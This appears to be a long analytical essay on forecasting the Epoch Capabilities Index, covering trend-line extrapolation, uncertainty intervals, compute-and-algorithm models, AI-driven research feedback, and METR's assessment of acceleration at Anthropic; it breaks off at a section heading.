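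METR's time horizon estimates become less certain as models approach the limits of its tasks. Epoch AI lists a horizon of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a confidence interval of 29 to 93 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 289 minutes and an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes, so the top of its interval is about 11 times the bottom. It also averaged 75% on the tasks, up from 60% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measuring a model's limit requires enough tasks beyond that limit, and fewer of these remain as models improve. A forecast of the time horizon may therefore be off by a factor of two or more from measurement error alone.

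### Can one number describe capability?

The choice of benchmarks matters much more when models have different mixes of strengths, and critics of a single index argue that models differ too much to ignore this. For example, Claude models tend to be strong in coding but weak in vision, a profile Greg Burnham named "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

The same pattern appears in the errors of the single-number fit. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models must interpret images, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. If Epoch AI added many coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably gain on Gemini models in the index.

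Comparing AI models with people makes the problem more obvious. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can be right for both kinds of test. A Bayesian extension of the ECI therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Leaving out a correction for guessing, its formula is:

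expected score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

The four C values are the abilities, each a is that ability's weight on the benchmark, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A strong ability can make up for a weak one.

This version predicts scores left out of the fit better than the single index does, but its results depend more on assumptions. The table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6% full, and very different sets of abilities can fit so few scores equally well. To narrow them down, this version assumes that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, with a larger expected gain after a longer gap. Some of the rise over time may therefore come from this assumption, unlike in the ECI. Even with the assumption, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the forecast dates for AI overtaking them by months or years.

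The main reply to the critics is that one number already predicts most scores well. It explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores, but only on benchmarks with more than 40 results. For all benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues give an average of 71%, so benchmarks with 26 to 40 results must have averaged less than 71%. Both figures measure how well the index fits the scores used to calculate it, which is an easier test than predicting new scores.

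Zhu ran the harder test on the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four benchmarks cover professional or agentic work, and the other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge and following instructions. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. He first used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities behind scores that rise and fall together. He counted a factor only if it was stronger than the factors found in random data of the same size. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79. The second had a strength of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under this rule.

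When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Some of this overlap may exist only because newer models do better on almost everything. After he adjusted the scores on every benchmark for the models' release dates, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. But with only 96 configurations, the size of the fall was very uncertain, and the data were compatible with no fall at all.

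He then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The plain average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors together accounted for 81%. Both figures come from linear methods, which fitted best. Methods based on decision trees were less accurate overall, and they predicted better with the single index than with the three factors. The extra factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the improvement for the work benchmarks does not show that they measure a separate ability.

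A single index therefore loses some information, but not much when the aim is to compare models released around the same time. Zhu's data come from one leaderboard on one day, so they can't show whether the mix of abilities will last. A forecast three months ahead concerns models much like today's. Over three years, developers may make much faster progress in some areas than in others, and a correct forecast of the index would then be less informative about what models can do.

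### What resolution rules do about revisions

A forecasting question needs a rule for what happens if the index changes. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* matches a question in AI Digest's AI 2026 Forecasting Survey. It resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI changes its method, rescales the scores or updates the set of benchmarks, the latest official values count, so forecasters have to predict these revisions as well as AI progress.

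A second clause allows the person resolving the question to convert scores to the old scale or declare the result ambiguous if the scores "change their meaning". The boundary between the clauses is unclear. If Epoch AI picked two new anchor models, the scores would be rescaled, so the latest values would count, but the scores would also mean something different. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decision.

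Manifold groups the possible answers into five-point ranges. If the true score is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, a revision of 0.84 points moves it into another range about one time in six. Near a boundary, a much smaller revision is enough. In the September edition, Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169.91 on 31 December 2026, 0.09 points below the 170–175 range.

The rules on which AI systems count could matter more than revisions to the data. Manifold requires that running the AI cost no more than paying people to do the same work equally well, whereas the ECI uses a model's best score regardless of cost. In the September edition, GPT-5.5 Pro is three points above the standard GPT-5.5, which is equivalent to about 79 days of progress. Excluding such an expensive version could therefore change the answer by more than a typical revision. The person resolving the question can also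 count a model released in 2026 but tested later. Without that option, the answer could leave out a late release such as GPT-5.2 Pro, which raised the best score of 2025 by more than a point.

A forecasting question could avoid some of these problems by fixing the scale in advance. The resolver would convert the new values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was again 130 and GPT-5 was again 150. This would undo a change of units but not a change in the benchmarks. To handle that as well, the question could require the resolver to keep the old benchmark difficulties and slopes and estimate only the new model's capability from them. That should work for a few months, but over several years the leading models would saturate many of the old benchmarks.

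## The case for extending the trend line

The simplest way to forecast the ECI is to draw a straight line through the models that have led it and extend that line. This requires no theory of why AI improves. The main argument for this method is that the frontier has so far been close to straight. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, a line through the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 accounts for about 98% of the variation in their scores.

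That percentage somewhat overstates how well the line fits, because each new leader scores higher than the last by definition, and almost any steadily rising series gives a high figure. The size of the misses is more informative. Leaders are typically about 1.2 points from the line, and the largest miss, for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, is 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress.

A second argument is that progress has many causes, such as more computing power, better algorithms and better training data, and that their ups and downs partly cancel. If ten independent causes contribute equally to growth and each contribution varies by 30% from year to year, the total varies by less than 10%. But the real causes are not independent, because the same investors pay for chips, researchers and data, and a fall in investment would slow all of them at once. The leading models also come mostly from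 one company, OpenAI, which built 10 of the 13. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best model from any other company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, was 5.8 points lower. Without OpenAI's models, the frontier would have been about five months further back.

Fitting a straight line also leaves little room for wishful thinking. Someone who models the causes of progress has to estimate each one, and can keep adjusting the estimates until the forecast looks right. Two people who fit a line to the same leading models get the same forecast, though they still have to decide which models to include and where the line should start.

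### Which models count

Epoch AI fits separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. It fits each line only to models that had the highest score of their kind when they came out. Epoch AI counts everything released up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a non-reasoning model, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It counts everything released later as a reasoning model. This rule is crude and puts OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, in the reasoning group. The mistake does not affect the line, because GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 when the leader had 144.6.

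The line for reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year and the other line by 6.4, which Epoch AI rounds to 14 and 6. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and is almost five points above the other line on that date.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports treating the two groups separately, because it found a clear acceleration in several capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It also warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and the measures lean towards programming and mathematics. The 14-point rate may therefore be too high for AI capability in general, even if it is right for the index.

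Other starting points are defensible. Since GPT-4 in March 2023, 18 models have led the whole index. A line through all of them rises by 13.6 points a year, but it fits badly at the start, where GPT-4 is nine points above it. A line through only the eight leaders from GPT-5 onwards rises by 16.7 points a year. For the end of 2026, the line through all 18 leaders gives 168.7, Epoch AI's line gives 169.9 and the line through the last eight gives 172.1, a spread of about three months of progress. For October 2028, they give 193, 195 and 201, so the choice of starting point matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

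### From a line to a 90% interval

Epoch AI's interval allows for the possibility that the index values are wrong, and that the next leader might not fall on the line even if they are right. To account for errors in the index, Epoch AI finds the leaders in each of the 500 resampled versions and fits a new line through them, with intercept a and slope b. To account for leaders falling off the line, it measures their scatter around each line as a standard deviation, s, with ν degrees of freedom, where ν is the number of leaders minus two.

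The probability that a leading model released on date t scores no more than x is then an average over all the versions:

F(x | t) = (1/D) × Σ T_ν((x − a − b × t) ÷ s)

Each of the D = 500 versions has its own a, b, s and ν. T_ν is the cumulative form of the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal curve. Statisticians use it when they must estimate scatter from few observations. With 13 leaders and 11 degrees of freedom, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.80 standard deviations above the line, compared with 1.64 under the normal curve.

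The published values can serve as an example of one of the 500 versions. The line fitted to them reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026, and they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.16 points. A score of 171 is 0.94 standard deviations above the line, so a leading model released that day has about an 82% chance of scoring 171 or less. For every possible score, Epoch AI averages this probability across the 500 versions. The interval runs from the score where the average reaches 5% to the score where it reaches 95%.

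Epoch AI's interval for 31 December runs from 166.2 to 176.3. The textbook prediction interval for a straight line, applied to the same 13 published values, would run only from 167.3 to 172.5, because it treats those values as exact. Epoch AI's interval is nearly twice as wide because it allows for errors in the index itself, which are larger for models far above the two anchors.

The interval is also lopsided, extending 3.7 points below the central forecast and 6.4 points above it. One likely reason is that the leader in a resampled index is often a model whose score came out too high by chance. This happens more easily when several models at the top have close scores, as in 2026, and it pulls the later part of the line upwards.

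### The forecasts against the results

The last leading model used to fit Epoch AI's trend line, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, 86 days later, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The interval runs from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts the model at 166, 0.7 points above the line. Epoch AI's page on the model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gave 167, 1.7 points above the line. Both scores are well inside the interval.

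The next model to lead was actually Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released two days before GPT-6 Astra. Lee gives it 164, which is higher than Claude Fable 5's 162.5 but 1.2 points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra was slightly above the line.

These misses are about as small as the index can measure. Lee lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, but the forecast used data that had it at 161.1, so the index had changed by at least 0.4 points in the meantime. If the other leading models rose by a similar amount, GPT-6 Astra was even closer to the original line. The results are a good sign for the line over three months, but there are only two of them, two days apart, and they were unlikely to fall outside an interval 8.8 points wide.

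GPT-6 Astra's overall score also hides a large difference between subjects. Lee gives it a mathematics ECI of 170, a record, but a software engineering ECI of 164, three points below Claude Fable 5.1's. A trend line through the general index forecasts the overall score but not which subjects will account for the gains.

The newer models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the ECI (Hong, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Forecasting the index accurately is therefore not the same as forecasting when a model could do such a job.

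The year-end forecast of 169.9 can't be checked yet. To reach it, the frontier would have to gain 3.9 points on GPT-6 Astra's 166 in 119 days, a rate of 12 points a year. That is slightly slower than the trend, because GPT-6 Astra scored above the trend line.

169.9 is probably a little too high as a forecast of the highest score at the end of the year, because the trend line keeps rising between records while the highest score stays the same. On an average day between September 2024 and June 2026, the latest record among reasoning models was about 32 days old. The line rises 1.3 points in that time, so a better central forecast is about 168.7.

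The published interval doesn't suit that question very well either. Its lower end, 166.2, is almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's score, and the highest score so far can fall only if Epoch AI revises it. So nearly all the uncertainty is about how far the highest score will rise, which depends partly on whether a company releases a strong model before the deadline.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval does not account for a trend break after the last data point, but this matters little over a few months. Suppose progress had slowed on 9 June 2026 from 14.2 points a year to 6.4, the rate for non-reasoning models. The frontier would reach 165.5 by the end of the year, only 0.7 points below the interval, and a forecaster would have had trouble telling the slowdown from chance. By October 2028, the same slowdown would put the frontier 18 points below the old line. Epoch AI ends its weekly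 forecasts on 1 January 2027, before this problem becomes serious.

### The extrapolation to October 2028

Ho and colleagues extended their trend line much further, from October 2025 to October 2028, though they called the extrapolation naive. They measured a rise of 0.55 capability units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year, which is close to the rate Epoch AI later found.

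Their central forecast was a capability of about 4.4 units. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had 2.65, and three years of growth at 0.55 units a year brings that to 4.3. The total is 4.4 if the growth starts in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The difference of 0.1 units is about 2.4 ECI points, or two months of progress, which is too small to matter much on this scale.

Ho and colleagues' forecast of 4.4 units is about 192 on the ECI scale. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend line, extended to October 2028, reaches 195. The two forecasts, made nearly a year apart, differ by less than three months of progress, mostly because progress since the first has been a little faster than Ho and colleagues expected. Growth of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5 would have put the frontier at about 164 when GPT-6 Astra was released with a score of 166. The conversion between the scales is too rough for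 a two-point gap to mean much, so a third of the way through its period, the forecast is still roughly accurate.

The conversion to task time is much less certain. Ho and colleagues expected a METR time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The table applies their conversion formula to GPT-5's score of 2.65 plus three years of growth.

| Units gained a year | Capability after three years | Horizon in 168-hour weeks | Horizon in 40-hour weeks | Doubling time |
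|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.6 | 11 | 5.0 months |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 7.9 | 33 | 4.1 months |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 30 | 125 | 3.4 months |

The first and last rows reproduce the published interval if a week means all 168 hours. But on the same basis, the central rate gives about 8 weeks, not 17. Starting from 4.4 units gives 11 weeks, and starting from about 4.5 would give 17.

The definition of a week matters even more. METR's horizons count working time, but the published forecast of 17 weeks uses 168-hour weeks. In 40-hour weeks, it becomes 71 weeks, and the central result is 33 weeks. Someone who reads "17 weeks" as about four months of a person's job would underestimate the published forecast by a factor of about four.

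Ho and colleagues also give two doubling times for the same trend, about five months in the text and about four in a footnote. The footnote is right, because a rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 annually, which is a doubling every 4.1 months. Five months matches the slowest rate in the table. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 440-fold at a doubling time of 4.1 months, compared with about 150-fold at five months.

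When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14.2 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.2 months, which is almost the same as the footnote's estimate. The two estimates are not independent, because both are based on how the same kind of index has moved with METR's measurements.

### How the fitting window changes the answer

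METR fits a trend directly to the time horizons it measures, so it doesn't need the conversion, but the result still depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table extends each trend from a horizon of five hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

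| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in three years | Five-hour horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 times | 48 times | 6 working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 times | 330 times | 41 working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 times | 5,100 times | 12 working years |

Over three months, the forecast ranges from about seven hours to about ten, depending on the window. METR's measurement error for a single recent model is larger than that difference, so the next few results could not easily show which window was best. Over three years, the forecasts from the longest and shortest doubling times differ by a factor of more than 100, ranging from a model that could handle a project of a month and a half to one that could handle a project taking up a large part of a career.

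A short window follows the current pace more closely, but it includes fewer models, and a temporary burst of progress can dominate it. A long window averages over such bursts but reacts slowly when the pace changes. It is also unclear how much the pace has changed. When Epoch AI looked for a single change of pace in METR's series, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, whereas going from doubling every 196 days to doubling every 89 days would be a speed-up of more than 100%.

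The ECI looks easier to forecast than time horizons, partly because each index point represents a percentage change in the time horizon. The three starting points gave ECI forecasts for October 2028 that were at most about nine points apart, but at five points per doubling, nine points change the implied time horizon by a factor of about 3.5.

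## The case for modelling the causes of progress

A straight-line forecast works only while the causes of progress keep growing at their old pace. That is usually a safe assumption over three months. Over three years, companies may run short of money, chips or electricity, or AI systems may take over much of the research. Forecasters who model causes therefore estimate each main input separately: training compute (the computing power used to train a model), the efficiency of the algorithms, and the work of researchers.

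### Splitting the index into compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues linked their capability scale to training compute with one equation:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute, the number of calculations its developer used to train it. The value k sets how much capability rises as compute grows, and b covers everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability.

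The effects of compute and better algorithms are hard to separate in historical data, because the leading models have gained both at the same time. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Within a family, k is the slope of capability against ln F. The estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. At that average, doubling the compute adds about 2.8 ECI points, and a tenfold increase adds about nine.

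With k fixed, they calculated b for every model as C − k × ln F and tracked it over time among the leading models. They left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output and so benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own total. The value of b rose by 0.297 units a year, or about seven ECI points. Dividing by k and taking the exponential converts this rise into a compute saving. Since exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, a developer needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

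The range around that figure is wide, from 1 to 50 times, largely because estimates of k differ. A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better algorithms must account for more of the progress. The low k from LLaMA 3.1 implies a 20-fold saving each year, compared with fourfold for LLaMA 2. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but had no strong reason to drop it. The result also depends on which models count as leading. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability, the central estimate rose to nine times a year.

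This result is more useful for forecasting the index when expressed as the yearly gain at constant compute, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.1 to 0.5 units, or roughly 2 to 12 ECI points. The frontier was rising by about 13 points a year, so if training compute stopped growing, the index might lose most of its growth or hardly any. The equation also assumes that k stays the same, although new algorithms could help large models more than small ones.

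### Predicting scores from compute

Earlier forecasters tried to predict benchmark scores directly from compute. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen's 2024 work on language models found that scores roughly follow an S-curve as compute grows, and noted that forecasts are especially difficult before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

On the hypothetical hard benchmark from earlier, ten times the compute raises the expected score from 2% to 4% for a model at 115, but from 38% to 60% for a model at 150. A forecaster who has seen only the first increase has little basis for predicting the second.

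Using an index avoids some of this difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

### What slower compute growth would do

The equation can show how much a slowdown in compute would matter. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms account for 0.297 and compute for the remaining 0.253. At the average k, compute's share corresponds to training compute growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year.

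If this growth halves, the yearly factor falls from 4.5 to the square root of 4.5, or about 2.1, because growth is multiplicative. The index then falls behind its old trend by k × ½ × ln 4.5 each year. The table gives this shortfall in ECI points. In the last row, algorithmic progress halves as well.

| Assumption | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall after four years |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.12, algorithms unaffected | 2.1 | 8.6 |
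| k = 0.168, algorithms unaffected | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| k = 0.20, algorithms unaffected | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| Algorithmic progress also halves | 6.5 | 26 |

After one year, the slowdown in the first three rows would be hard to distinguish from errors in the index and the usual scatter around the trend line, but after four years it would amount to eight to thirteen months of lost progress.

The uncertainty about k matters less than whether algorithmic progress also slows. It plausibly would, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

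### A forecast with a slowdown in it

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which compute drives both parts. The model forecasts METR time horizons, but the same reasoning applies to the ECI because it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon.

Their model has two steps. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

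growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

In the second, the efficiency of the algorithms depends on the compute that researchers have for experiments:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second equation holds only in the long run, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress moves halfway to its new rate within months when compute growth changes. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the two steps combine into a simple rule:

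growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

If compute growth halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so the long-run doubling time of seven months that Whitfill and colleagues started from would become fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. The fit flattened slightly at the top, though, and they don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

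Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%. Ho and colleagues' average k implies a 54% increase when converted to task time by their own method. Their k for LLaMA 3.1 alone implies 36%, so the disagreement probably comes from which models each team used. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times more efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

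For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the 2029–2030 rate would continue afterwards. Their forecast reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, whereas the simple trend reaches it in 2029. At 80% reliability, the forecast reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than the trend does.

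The delays are longer for harder milestones because a company reaches the easier ones before growth in compute slows, or soon after. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 at the start of 2028. A milestone two doublings away on that date arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the model, which barely changed the result. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45%. The result was much more sensitive to diminishing returns. When they let γ fall as compute grew, as the flattening in their data suggested, the delay to a one-week time horizon increased from two years to seven.

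Until about 2028, this forecast is nearly the same as an extension of the trend, so accuracy before then would be weak evidence that the predicted slowdown is right. Its starting pace already looks too slow, because METR later estimated a doubling time of little more than four months for the period since 2023. The model also treats compute as the only bottleneck, which rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up research on their own, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

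### When AI does the research

AI systems that improve algorithms could create a feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at finding further improvements. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that such a loop will rapidly accelerate progress. Whether a loop accelerates or fades depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

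The version of the Whitfill and colleagues model with researchers in it can serve as an illustration. It combines compute and labour as inputs to research, with labour having a weight of α. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that their useful labour is proportional to the efficiency of the algorithms, A, and that compute stays fixed. Then:

growth of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

If αλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates even without new chips. If it is smaller, each improvement takes longer than the last. Whitfill and colleagues quote estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ ÷ β. Their product, αλ ÷ β, is about 0.64, which is below the threshold of 1, so if these estimates are right, progress would slow unless compute kept growing.

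That result is fragile. The estimates describe one company in a period when people did the research. If λ ÷ β were 1.5 instead of 0.95, the product would pass the threshold. It might also pass if better algorithms made AI researchers cleverer as well as cheaper, since useful labour would then grow faster than A. Even a weak loop can speed up progress for some time before it fades, and that temporary increase is enough to make a forecast wrong.

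Forecasters have tried to measure how much AI already helps researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Since coding is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa (2026), of METR, used several economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled it, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

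If doubling researchers' output counts as doubling labour in the model above, with λ equal to 1, algorithmic progress becomes 2^0.67, or about 1.6, times as fast. Compute's contribution stays the same, so the index rises only about 1.3 times as fast.

### Anthropic's index and METR's assessment

Anthropic looks for such an acceleration in its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR examined these data as part of 11 weeks of work at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a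 la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR's overall judgement, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more cautious than that interval. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

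METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace.

This is hard to explain with a model in which only compute matters, because such a model predicts no acceleration unless compute for experiments grew faster. If the split that Ho and colleagues found for the industry applies to Anthropic, and compute contributed as much as before, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.7 times as fast for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. The figure ranges from about 2.2 to 2.9 across their three values of k. Under the simple model above, doubling researchers' output would not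 speed up algorithmic progress that much.

Others can't check most of METR's evidence. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but argues that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster. He also agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much.

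METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. After seeing the internal data, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These disagreements make it less likely that METR simply adopted the company's view.

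In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### One company or the whole frontier

Epoch AI's public index shows a much smaller change. The line through the record-setting models since GPT-5 is less than a fifth steeper than the line through all record-setting reasoning models. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic was catching up. It went from well behind OpenAI in April 2026 to holding the record in June, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without the frontier speeding up. Including unreleased models also affects the comparison. Zvi concedes that Anthropic's public models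 alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

The equation for compute and algorithms helps to separate a one-time jump from a faster pace. If a company trains one model with four times more compute than its trend suggests, the average k gives a gain of about 5.5 ECI points. This gain happens once, and the index then continues at its old rate unless the company repeats the increase. A lasting improvement in research would instead raise the rate. With only one or two models after the change, the two cases look the same. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell.

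Statistical tests can also report an acceleration that isn't there. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark data in which capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. However, it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If the prior probability of a doubling in pace is one in five and the test detects every real one, a positive result raises that probability only to about 40%. METR's interval for the AECI lies well above 1, which is stronger evidence than one such positive result, but the interval would be too narrow if someone had picked October 2025 as the turning point after looking at the scores.

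METR says the figure might be too high because the AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam makes a broader version of the first point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can handle. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

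Naam's data do not cover Anthropic in the same detail, so they don't directly contradict METR. But they matter especially for feedback models, because the strength of the feedback loop depends on how well AI does real research. If the index rises faster than that ability, a forecaster who uses the index to stand in for it will overestimate the loop's strength.

If the whole frontier sped up to 1.9 times the rate Ho and colleagues measured, it would be about three points above the old trend after three months and 35 points above it after three years. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

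### More parameters, more error

People who prefer trend lines object that a causal model has more unknowns. A trend line needs only a slope and a starting point, while a causal forecast needs k, the pace of algorithmic progress, future compute growth and perhaps the strength of a feedback loop, none of which is known well. If compute grew threefold a year instead of sixfold, the index would be 2.8 points lower after one year and 11 points lower after four, even if k were exactly right. The equation also did not predict the speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024, because b reflects improvements in algorithms only after they have happened.

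However, the errors partly cancel. A forecaster who sets k too low will set the growth of b too high, because the two have to add up to the past growth of the index. As long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, the forecast matches the trend line whatever the value of k. An error in k affects the forecast only when compute growth changes, and then the trend line is wrong as well.

In the earlier example, where compute growth halves and algorithmic progress is unaffected, the trend line is 12 points too high after four years if the true k is 0.168. A forecaster who used the causal model and foresaw the slowdown, but set k to 0.12 or 0.20, would be off by about two to three points. If algorithmic progress also halved and the forecaster hadn't allowed for it, the error would be 14 points, compared with 26 for the trend line. The causal model does worse if the slowdown never comes, because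 the same forecaster would then be 9 to 14 points too low and the trend line would be right.

A causal forecast is worth the extra parameters only if forecasters can predict the inputs better than the index itself. They may be able to do this for compute, because companies plan chip purchases and data centres years ahead, but they have no such plans to consult for algorithms. A forecaster who relies on OpenAI's spending projections can at least revise the forecast when those projections change, while one who extrapolates the index's trend has to wait until new models fall below it.

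## The case for expert and crowd judgement

People can use information that a trend line omits, such as news that a company is about to release a stronger model. They can allow for a delayed launch, a company's reasons for hiding or advertising a result, and shortages of money or electricity that have not yet slowed progress. They can also put a probability on something that has never happened. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. A straight-line extrapolation excludes that possibility, and a causal model includes it only if its builder added a feedback loop.

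People may still weigh such information badly. In AI Digest's survey of forecasts of AI progress in 2025, many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, because high scores would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that they overestimated this reluctance, which helped make their forecasts too low. Companies' silence matters less for the ECI because most of the scores it uses come from Epoch AI's own tests and outside leaderboards.

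### Surveys, panels and markets

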